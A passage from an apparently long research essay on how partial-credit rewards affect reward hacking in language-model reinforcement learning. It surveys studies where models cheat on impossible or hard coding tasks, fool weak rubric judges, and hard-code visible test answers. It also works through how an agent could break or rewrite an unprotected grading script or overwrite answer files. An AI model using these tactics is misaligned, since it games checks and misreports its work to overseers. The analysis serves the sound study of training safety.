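Redefining a function takes a single step, and the prompt gives the function's name, so the experiment can't show whether partial credit helps a policy assemble an exploit from several steps. It tests only whether partial credit makes an available exploit less attractive. Qwen3-4B is also a small model, and a larger one might learn to solve hard problems faster or find the exploit sooner.

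The binary reward also wasn't strictly binary, because both versions added 0.5 points for code that compiled. This reduces the exploit's GRPO advantage only slightly, from 3.87 to 3.70 if eight of fifteen honest programs compile and none passes the tests. But the extra points let the policy learn something from groups without any solution, which a strictly binary reward would not have done. The policy could also solve some of the problems before training, so the exploit sometimes competed with honest solutions under either reward. Problems that the policy could not solve at all would test the argument better.

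### Honest solutions compete better than partial ones

Making the problems easier had a clearer effect. The standard training set contained 992 problems, and the model's starting success rate on them was 20%. Wong and colleagues built two more sets of the same size with starting rates of 38% and 49%. Exploits took over in every unprotected run on the standard set, but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set. On the easiest set, exploitation also began about 70 training steps later on average, and the models could solve about four percentage points more of the test problems afterwards.

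Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps to test whether the policy just needed more time to learn the exploit. The rates of exploitation hardly changed, so in the runs that escaped the exploit, the policy seems to have settled on honest solutions.

This supports the idea that honest rewards compete with an exploit, but it doesn't show that partial rewards compete well enough. A complete solution earns the same reward as the exploit, but a program that passes half the tests earns less, so the exploit keeps its advantage over that program however often the policy writes it. Easier problems may also change other things, such as how often the model tries to redefine the function.

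### What models do when they can't pass honestly

If an exploit is most attractive when honest work can't succeed, models should cheat more on impossible tasks than on difficult ones, and more on difficult tasks than on easy ones. There is a good deal of evidence about this from trained models, but it is indirect because the experiments don't vary the reward used in training.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written specification. They told models to follow the specification, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks in large software projects, but on 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of alteration. How often a model cheats therefore depends on more than whether the task is impossible.

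Letting models submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, so repeated failure made some difference. Giving them an alternative to failure had a much larger effect. When Zhong and colleagues let the models stop and flag a faulty task for a human, which ended the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

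Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found even larger differences between more recent models. They wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it, and told the models that a task would be accepted only if all five tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. In a later addition to the study, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time.

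Ozer and Nti then added an instruction saying that the specification took priority, that the model should leave the contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. With this instruction, there was no cheating in 280 attempts across seven models. This fits the idea that models cheat less when an honest result counts for something, but the instruction also told them directly not to fit their code to the faulty test, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

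These tasks also show where partial credit would fall short in training. A correct program passes four of the five tests, so a graded reward would give it 0.8. If fifteen programs in a group are correct and one cheats, the cheating program's RLOO advantage is 0.2 under the graded reward, compared with 1 under a binary reward. Its GRPO advantage is 3.87 with either reward, because all the correct programs score the same.

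Designers who want a model to learn reward hacking use impossible tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning environment built for this purpose from 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Honest solutions would fail these tests, so a model could succeed in training only through an exploit, such as ending the program before the tests ran or returning the expected outputs directly.

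Impossible tasks are an unusual case, though, and *CheatBench* (2026) warns that they can leave a model unsure what its user expects. Difficult but possible tasks avoid this problem. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, making them harder by, for example, allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. At every level, the models could cheat by reading a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug in the game's code. For most combinations of model and puzzle, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning had little effect, so difficulty seems to have mattered more than pressure in the prompt.

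Results from other settings support the same conclusion. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models and reports that more of them tended to try cheating on harder programming tasks, near the limit of what models could solve. In one *CheatBench* test, the original instructions asked models to beat the best available chess programs. Cheating fell sharply when the researchers instead asked the models to show their ability against other players.

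*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about what happens inside a model before it cheats. The researchers had models write stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly, and used the difference in average internal activity between the two kinds of story as a measure of a task going badly. In Qwen3.6-27B, this measure rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on impossible programming tasks. On one task, where the model cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of this difference from the model's internal activity cut the rate to 39%. In the runs where it did not cheat, the model kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit.

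A graded score might have a similar effect by showing the model that its work is improving, but Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not test this. Their findings also differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was high both in runs that failed honestly and in runs that cheated, so a sense of failure doesn't always distinguish the two.

### Rewarding an honest admission of failure

OpenAI has come closest to putting the argument into practice, though with a different kind of reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some programming tasks lacked necessary network access or hardware, and others were too large. OpenAI's reason is much like the one behind partial credit: a model may learn to cheat or trick a fallible grader because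 it earns a high reward when it succeeds.

In OpenAI's test of deception on programming tasks, 17% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. When OpenAI asked questions about images it had removed, the rates were 9% for GPT-5 and 87% for o3. But the two models also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI does not report results for a version of GPT-5 without this training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

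The training also did not stop GPT-5 from cheating on 54% of one set of impossible tasks in experiments by Zhong and colleagues. They had told it to stop and explain any faulty tests, but unless it could flag the task, it kept receiving failure messages and more chances to submit.

A reward for admitting failure gives a model an honest way to earn something on a task where no further progress is possible, and a designer can set that reward as high as the reward for a solution. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed, however, gives an honest attempt less than full marks whenever it fails a test, even if the test is wrong, so an exploit that gets full marks still earns more.

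## Whether partial credit can carry a policy to behaviour it never samples

Before training, a developer can look for an exploit by sampling the policy many times. If the exploit never appears, a binary reward cannot reinforce it until a rollout contains all of it. Partial credit could still lead the policy to the exploit by gradually changing what it samples. Researchers have tested this effect almost entirely on behaviour they wanted, such as correct programs and solved puzzles.

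These results apply to exploits only if the steps of an exploit also earn partial credit. The researchers chose scores that measure progress towards a correct solution, and no designer deliberately scores progress towards an exploit. The experiments therefore show what partial credit can do when it rewards the steps a behaviour requires, but they don't measure how often an exploit's steps earn credit.

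### A task the model had never solved

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a language model more reliable at what it could already do. Their main evidence comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts passes every check. Trained models do better than their starting models at pass@1, but the starting models catch up or overtake them when k is large.

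*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this view on tasks that the starting model failed even with many attempts. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape, which is a row of colours. A program can remove the colour at the front, add a colour at the back, and choose where the robot goes next based on the colour it removed. Sun and colleagues invented the programming notation and the puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

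Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. One of its programs was meant to reject a tape as soon as a colour broke the pattern, so it would have missed any sequence that started later on the tape. A correct program goes back to an earlier stage of the search and keeps reading.

Sun and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 742 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles per step. With a binary reward, the model learned nothing because every attempt scored 0. With the pass rate as the reward, scores rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. Another run began with the pass rate and then switched to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test, but the success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

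Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 gives one success about every 13 steps, and under GRPO a lone success in a group gets the largest possible advantage. This suggests that the warm-up with partial credit only had to make complete solutions common enough for a few to earn the binary reward, rather than teach the model to solve the puzzles. An exploit could spread in the same way, occurring at a rate close to zero for hundreds of steps after the partial credit ends and then quickly becoming dominant.

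The same pattern appeared when Sun and colleagues trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on the same puzzles. A warm-up of 100 steps of pass-rate training also made later binary training faster and steadier on a related family of puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Instruct could occasionally solve.

Pass-rate training failed on PREPEND, a harder family in which the program has to put certain colours at the front of the tape but can only add colours at the back. One solution is to mark the end of the tape, add the new colours, and then move every original colour from the front to the back. During training, the pass rate rose slightly and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the puzzles and the limits of the model. The scoring may also have contributed. The tests check the final tape, and a program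 with two of the three steps right still produces the wrong tape for almost every input, so it receives almost no reward even though the reward is graded.

### Easier tasks can be stepping stones too

Training on easier puzzles first can also lead a policy to behaviour it never samples. Sun and colleagues tried this with HAS. After some basic exercises, one version of the model practised recognising patterns in the tape, and another practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two kinds of practice were about equally difficult, but the model that practised patterns went on to master HAS, while the other got stuck at a low success rate.

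In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found something similar with a path-finding task. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must write out the path from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never managed this. They then replaced half of the training problems with graphs that had five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. With a reward only for correct answers, it eventually learned the large graphs as well.

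Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

This matters for exploits because a binary reward on a hard task doesn't prevent a policy from learning intermediate steps on other training tasks. The policy could learn a simple form of an exploit on an easy task, where that form earns full reward, and then extend it to a hard task where it had never tried the exploit. Neither experiment tested this, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the behaviour being a legitimate solution.

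Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two methods that give credit for individual reasoning steps, and both failed on the large graphs. These methods finish the attempt several times from a given step to estimate how much that step raises the chance of a correct answer. If every continuation fails, every step gets zero credit. A pass rate can avoid this problem because it scores results the policy already achieves, such as passing one test, even if no attempt fully succeeds.

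When Prakash and Buvanesh had stronger models finish the attempts, about half of the steps or slightly more received nonzero credit. The policy still didn't learn the task and often ended up repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models were too different from the policy, so credit based on their success was a poor guide to what the policy should do next.

### Credit for every small improvement

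In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit on a much easier task. They trained models to produce a particular line from a film. With a binary reward, Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line, which it initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

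They then scored each output by its edit distance from the line, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the line. For a mathematics competition problem, they used a language model to give credit for any of five parts of the known solution. Clay and colleagues conclude that a model can learn behaviour that has negligible probability at the start if the reward is sufficiently dense and correct. In their view, the limit that sceptics have found applies only to sparse rewards.

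This evidence supports the claim that partial credit can take a policy to new behaviour, but only under unusually good conditions. Both rewards are built from the correct answer. With edit distance, every correct edit increases the reward, so the policy never has to make several correct edits before getting more credit. A graded reward would match the steps of an exploit this closely only by accident.

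The 0.5% figure isn't a general threshold either. In DELTA, the binary phase succeeded after hundreds of steps with a success rate below 1%. The lowest rate at which a behaviour can still be learned depends on how many attempts the training run includes and how strongly it reinforces each success.

### Thousands of ordinary programming problems

Li and colleagues found that, on an ordinary mixture of tasks, models trained on pass rates solved no more problems than models trained on binary rewards. They should have solved more if partial credit could regularly lead models to solutions they never sample. The study trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 newer ones, keeping the settings the same except for the reward and the training method. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over all 403.

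| Model and training method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

At pass@1, the two rewards performed about equally, except on Qwen3-4B, which did better with the binary reward. At pass@16, the binary reward was ahead in all four comparisons by about two percentage points. Each difference amounts to only seven to nine problems, so any single one could be noise, but there is no sign that the pass-rate reward helped the models solve more problems within 16 attempts.

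The DeepSeek model trained with GRPO also solved nearly the same problems under either reward. On the training set, Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. The pass-rate and binary versions agreed on 97% of these problems, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. The pass-rate version alone solved 45, and the binary version alone solved 52. On the test set, the two versions agreed on 94%.

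Two changes to the reward made little difference. Giving harder tests more weight led to 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. Using the pass rate for the first 256 of the 768 updates and the binary reward for the rest gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout. This schedule closely resembles the one that worked in DELTA, so the schedule alone can't explain DELTA's success.

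### Why more feedback did not raise the ceiling

Li and colleagues checked whether the updates from partial credit actually pointed towards correct programs. They used their 392 problems without a fully successful attempt, and took a correct program for each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then made one small GRPO update based on the failed attempts and measured how it changed the probability of the correct program y*:

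Δ = log π_after(y* | x) − log π_before(y* | x)

A positive Δ means the update made the correct program more likely. With the pass rate as the reward, Δ was close to zero on most problems. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group and gave it the full reward, Δ was clearly more positive under either reward. A single complete success therefore made the correct program more likely much more reliably than a group of partial successes did.

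The partial successes had effects that tended to cancel out. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement for each attempt separately on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, reinforcing or discouraging some attempts made the correct program more likely, while doing so with others made it less likely.

One reason is that, on 57.4% of these problems, the pass rate reinforced a program with the wrong approach while discouraging a nearly correct one. The group contained both kinds of program on 318 of the problems, and on 116 of these (36.5%), a program with the wrong approach passed more tests than any nearly correct one.

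Both figures depend on a language model's judgement of which programs were nearly correct. When Li and colleagues tried a second judge and several versions of the instructions, the 36.5% figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, but the 57.4% figure varied from 21.5% to 57.5%. Updates that push in the wrong direction may therefore be much less common than the main result suggests. The measurement of Δ also follows only one correct program per problem through one update, and the policy could meanwhile be moving towards a different correct program.

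*Beyond Binary* argues that the plain pass rate misdirects training because it weights easy and hard tests equally, and that better weights can make partial success a reliable guide. The weights that Li and colleagues tried didn't help, but they only approximated a method that Xiaomi had used for its MiMo model without publishing all the details, so this result doesn't rule out other weightings.

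### Why DELTA gave a different result

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because training on the pass rate alone also stalled far short of full success in DELTA. They disagree about whether partial credit can prepare a model for binary training, but they used very different tasks.

The models that Li and colleagues trained could already solve many of their training problems. By the end of binary training, the DeepSeek model had solved 77% of them at least once. When a model can already solve many problems, a binary reward has many successes to reinforce from the start, and what the model learns on one problem can help it with others. The HAS puzzles provided no successes to learn from, so partial credit was the only usable signal.

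The HAS puzzles also all depend on the same missing skill. In 550 training steps, the model made about 420,000 attempts at essentially one algorithm. Li and colleagues sampled more attempts in total, but spread them over thousands of problems, averaging about 220 each. Even if partial credit made a solution to one of the 774 unsolved problems slightly more likely, the model may not have returned to that problem often enough to find it. Sun and colleagues similarly warn that a large mixture of problems dilutes the signal from the hardest ones.

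This means that a policy is more likely to learn an exploit that works on many tasks. If a trick works in only one training environment, the policy gets few attempts at it, as with a single hard problem in a large collection. If thousands of tasks share a grader with a weakness, the situation is more like the HAS puzzles, because partial progress on any of the tasks can make the exploit more likely on all of them.

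Neither study covers agents that take many actions and react to the results, but developers have met the same problem when training them. *T1* (2026), a project on training agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, reports that complete successes were too rare under a binary reward to provide a useful signal. Its developers switched to rewarding the number of checks an agent satisfied. This shows where developers are most tempted to use partial credit, but it isn't a controlled comparison of the behaviours an agent can learn under each reward.

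### Two rewards for video puzzles

A comparison with video models shows how much the starting success rate matters. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. The video has to show a path that avoids the walls in Maze, paths that connect pairs of coloured end points without overlapping in FlowFree, and boxes being pushed onto targets in Sokoban.

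The graded reward for FlowFree combined four measures:

reward = 0.35 × (end points preserved) + 0.30 × (colours connected) + 0.20 × (grid filled) + 0.15 × (valid paths)

The table shows success rates in per cent. The binary results are from after 1,000 training steps.

| Puzzle | Before this training | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
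| Sokoban | 2.9 | not reported | 6.1 |

On Maze, the binary reward worked at least as well as the graded one. On FlowFree, the success rate stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% with the binary reward, while the graded reward roughly tripled it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the FlowFree result to a cold-start problem, in which successes are too rare for the model to learn from.

That explanation may be incomplete. If every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about a third of groups of 16 would contain at least one success. The successes may instead have been concentrated on a few easy puzzles, leaving most groups with none. The model already solved FlowFree occasionally, so the result shows that partial credit can make a rare behaviour more common, not that it can produce one the model never samples. Even with the graded reward, the model failed on 92% of the puzzles.

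When Zhu and colleagues removed the usual training penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the model could drift towards implausible images that satisfied parts of the automatic checker. This exploitation involved collecting partial points rather than assembling a multi-step exploit, but it came from the same kind of reward that helped with FlowFree.

### An analogy from evolution

Biologists have a related question about how evolution can produce a complex feature that is useful only when complete. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied it with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. An organism got extra processing time for performing logic functions on strings of bits. Performing the hardest function, EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two inputs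 agree, multiplied an organism's processing time by 32, while the eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced more different genomes on average (about 21.5 million) than the populations rewarded for every function (12.2 million). They failed because selection didn't preserve the simpler functions from which EQU evolved in the other populations.

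No particular simpler function was essential to evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues withheld the reward for each simpler function and for every pair, and EQU still evolved in at least one of ten populations each time. If policies learn exploits in a similar way, removing credit for one intermediate step may only lead the policy to learn the exploit through other steps.

The experiment by Lenski and colleagues is an analogy, not evidence about language models. Evolution keeps thousands of different organisms alive at once, while training adjusts a single policy. The experiment also included simpler functions that were useful parts of the complex one. Lenski and colleagues acknowledge that some readers might see this as stacking the deck, but reply that evolutionary theory requires this kind of foundation. It is an open question whether an exploit has such a foundation.

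Partial rewards didn't guarantee success either, since more than half of the fully rewarded populations never evolved EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had appeared one step earlier and was harmful at the time. In one of these, the mutation had destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but one of their descendants was the first in its population to perform EQU.

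### When partial credit opens a path and when it holds the policy back

A policy can face the same need to go backwards. Suppose it has a familiar approach that earns a partial score a but never full marks. A new approach earns full marks with probability q and a partial score b otherwise. With graded rewards, training favours the new approach on average only if

q + (1 − q)b > a

If b is greater than a, this is true even when q is zero, because incomplete attempts at the new approach already score better than the familiar one. Training therefore makes these attempts more common before any of them succeeds. This can lead to the complete behaviour only if the policy sometimes samples the new approach and keeps varying its attempts long enough to find the remaining steps.

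If b is less than a, the new approach has to succeed with a probability of at least

q = (a − b) / (1 − b)

before training favours it. For example, suppose a brute-force program passes 84% of the tests, while an unfinished version of the correct algorithm passes 50%. The correct algorithm then has to work in more than 68% of attempts before it pays better than brute force. Until then, partial credit holds the policy on a plateau. Under a binary reward, the brute-force program earns nothing, so any chance of success favours the correct algorithm, although the policy may wait a long time for one.

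This may be why the switch to a binary reward worked in DELTA. Training on the pass rate brought the policy close enough to succeed occasionally, and the binary reward then stopped rewarding programs that passed only some of the tests. On PREPEND, the policy never got close enough for a switch to help.

The same condition can discourage an exploit or favour it. Suppose that honest attempts earn 0.8, and that a failed attempt to tamper with the grader crashes the test run and earns 0. Training then favours tampering only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, so partial credit for honest work discourages the exploit. But an agent might finish its honest work first and then try to tamper in a way that loses no reward if it fails. In that case, a and b are both 0.8, and training favours tampering even if it has only a small chance of success.

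When tampering is risky, a later switch to a binary reward would remove the protection that partial credit provides. Honest but incomplete work would earn 0 instead of 0.8, the same as a failed exploit, so any chance of successful tampering would raise the expected reward on tasks that the policy can't solve honestly.

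## Whether the points fall on the steps of an exploit

Designers write graded rewards to measure honest progress, so whether the steps of an exploit also earn points is largely accidental and varies between rewards. If no step earns points on its own, a policy trained with partial credit has to find the whole exploit in one attempt, just as it would with a binary reward.

Some points reward a step towards a larger exploit. In the four-item checklist described earlier, each trick ticks its own item, so the policy can learn the tricks one at a time. Other points reward an easy behaviour that leads no further, and the policy settles on it. The remaining points can be earned only through honest progress, such as those for a hidden test that only a correct answer passes.

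A step leads toward a larger exploit if taking it makes the policy more likely to try the next one. Otherwise, it is a dead end. The size of the reward isn't enough to distinguish the two, because a dead end can earn a lot and ruin a training run while keeping the policy as far from a larger exploit as from a correct solution.

### Ten tests and one unprotected script

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that passes ten tests. The task description shows two of them, and the expected answer to one of the other eight is 0. The designer has forgotten to protect the script in the agent's working folder that compares the program's output with the expected answers. If the agent breaks the script, the whole attempt scores 0.

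The table compares the binary reward and the pass rate with two rewards that developers have used. The flat reward, from an experiment in *Agnostics*, gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0.2 to any other program that finishes without an error. The staged reward, from *SecureCodeRL*, gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without a crash and 0.6 for printing anything. A program can get up to 0.4 more, in proportion to the number of tests it passes.

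| Behaviour | Tests passed | Binary | Pass rate | Flat | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program with a bug | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Program that always prints "0" | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Program that stores the answers to the two visible tests | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Agent edits the script and breaks it | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent edits the script to approve everything | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

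Printing "0" makes the policy a little more likely to start storing the visible answers. Both programs ignore the problem and print fixed text, so the change takes only an extra condition, and it raises the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2. The policy may then pass another test or two by guessing common edge cases, such as the answer for an empty list, but it can't guess the rest. Nothing along the way rewards it for looking at the comparison script, so neither trick leads to tampering.

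An agent working on the honest program is closer to tampering, because it will run the tests, read error messages and open files while debugging, and may come across the script. But it earns the six points for correct answers, not for finding the script. The points also make tampering riskier, because an agent that breaks the script loses the 0.6 it already had.

Tampering takes at least three steps here. The agent has to find the script, work out that the grader uses that copy, and change it without breaking it. None of the four rewards gives points for these steps until the last step succeeds. If each step has a one in twenty chance of success, the policy needs about 8,000 attempts with or without partial credit.

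With a small change to the task, the agent would earn points for individual steps of the exploit. Suppose the expected answers are in ten separate files that the agent can overwrite. An agent with the honest program can now replace the answer to one failing test and raise its pass rate from 0.6 to 0.7, then replace another and reach 0.8. The number of steps it must take before its reward first rises falls to two, finding the files and overwriting one, which takes about 400 attempts. With the binary reward, the agent has to replace all four failing answers in the same attempt. If it goes on to another file only half the time after each replacement, that takes about 3,200 attempts.

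Rewarding the pass rate helps an agent learn to tamper with tests when it can tamper with one test at a time, though the help may be small. A capable agent would probably write a loop that overwrites all ten files at once, and a binary reward would reinforce that just as readily.

### Points for a program that merely runs

With the flat reward, the small model in *Agnostics* learned to submit programs that ignored the problem, and as a result it solved far fewer held-out problems. During training, its average reward from partial credit rose faster than its reward from complete solutions.

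A short calculation shows why printing "0" was attractive. Suppose an honest program solves the problem with probability s, crashes or runs out of time with probability c, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Its expected reward is

s + 0.2(1 − s − c)

while a program that prints "0" safely earns 0.2. The honest program does better only if s is greater than c/4. On a problem that the model never solves, any risk of a crash makes printing "0" the better choice.

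GRPO then enlarges the difference. *Agnostics* used groups of 32 attempts. If 16 programs crash and the other 16 print a wrong answer, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +1 and each crash gets −1, however small the partial reward is. Printing "0" is one of the safest ways to get the +1, because a program that simple is unlikely to crash.

The developers also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests. The model then tended to hard-code the answers to those tests and again claimed to be producing a draft. Storing those answers, as the program in the third row of the table does, brings a program no closer to passing the hidden tests. In both experiments, the model earned points for behavior that was not a step toward a larger reward.

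They gave up little by going back to a binary reward. The model's initial success rate was close to zero in some less common languages, but a rate as low as 0.09% was enough for it to begin learning. One training run may test 150,000 programs, so at that rate the model would find about 135 correct solutions.

The staged reward in *SecureCodeRL* looks easier to exploit. Its developers had found that about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, and one of their examples reads a number, doubles it and never prints the result. They wanted to credit a program for getting further than that. But their total reward consists of 60% of the staged score and 40% of a security score, and a program that only prints "0" contains nothing insecure. Even if it passes no test, it earns

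0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76

or three quarters of the maximum for ignoring the problem, compared with a fifth under the flat reward.

The published results can't show whether the policy settled there, as one would expect it to. After training, the best version wrote syntactically valid programs for 60% of the 20 test prompts, up from 45% before reinforcement learning. Two other trained versions fell to 15% and 25%. The average total reward was 0.41 for the best version and 0.40 for the rest. Every program got full marks for security, which alone accounts for 0.40. Under the staged score, the best version's valid programs should have added at least another 0.07, so the evaluation seems to have used something else, perhaps the plain pass rate. The developers list a comparison with a binary reward as future work.

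### When a judge awards the points

With a rubric, points depend on what a judge accepts, so behaviour that would fail a test can still earn them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. To check the judges, they had three leading models from different companies grade the answers with the same rubrics.

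Among the items for which the policy had newly earned credit since the previous check, they then measured the share (by weight) that all three stronger models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose over training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. So the weak judge gave many points for things the answers did not contain, and the policy learned to earn more of these points.

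Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these mistakes with the help of GPT-5.4, one of the three models that had checked the judges. In about a third of them, an item asked for two things, such as a diagnosis and the reason for it, and the judge gave the item's full weight to an answer that supplied only one. This is a form of partial credit that the designer didn't intend, and the policy gains nothing by adding the other half.

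As training went on, the policy produced more of each type of mistake in roughly the same proportions, whichever judge it trained with. If early tricks had been leading to more elaborate ones, one might expect those proportions to shift. But this is only weak evidence against such a progression. The categories describe how the judge went wrong, not how the policy built its answers, so a simple trick and an elaborate one could fall into the same category.

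### How easy items make up for a missed critical one

A more accurate judge does not solve the problem if the rubric rewards the wrong mixture of things. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

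When rated without the rubric, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for everything else. Factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the explanation is what rubrics can easily list. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to items that rewarded the presence of some content, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to items that checked that a statement was true or that something unwanted was missing. Writing down ten facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading.

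Rubric scores are usually weighted sums, so a policy can make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easy ones. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, the critical item, and 1 point for each of ten easy items, such as mentioning a common side effect. An answer with the critical item and two easy ones would get 7 of the 15 points, while an answer that omits the emergency advice but covers all ten easy items would get 10.

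Training also favours the easy items. Let each item have its own logit, as in the earlier model of a four-step exploit. The slope of the expected reward for an item with weight w and probability p is

w × p(1 − p) / 15

If the model includes the critical advice in 2% of its answers and each easy item in 30%, the slope is 0.0065 for the critical item and 0.014 for each easy one. Each easy item therefore gets about twice as much reinforcement as the critical one, though it is worth only a fifth as many points. The ten easy items together get 21 times as much reinforcement as the critical one.

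In the model, this imbalance is temporary. Once each easy item appears in 99% of answers, its slope is only about a tenth of the critical item's, and the critical item gets about half of the remaining reinforcement. Compensation of this kind delays learning of the critical item, but prevents it only if the easy items interfere, for example because the policy has learned to write answers so crowded that they no longer state the urgent advice clearly. If the rubric has no item for what the answer has lost, the policy is never rewarded for restoring it.

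The training results fit the early part of this process. The share of items the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for presence items and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the others. At 42.5%, the model still had a lot to gain from adding content. But Mahmoud and colleagues describe this analysis as correlational, and they trained only one model per configuration. The reference judges were language models, although they agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts tend to agree with one another.

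Each added fact or disclaimer earns its own points, so the policy can raise its score a little at a time, like the agent with the four-item checklist. But these additions only make the answers longer and don't lead to a larger exploit, such as an attack on the grader.

Some rubric tricks might develop into larger exploits. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe policies that repeat the rubric's keywords, for instance by stating "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it. Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. If such a claim earns the point for one rubric item, the policy can make the same claim about the next, and may eventually learn a general method of persuading the judge. Showing this would require tracing how the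 claims developed over training, from the first item they won to the rest.

### A robot arm that stopped halfway

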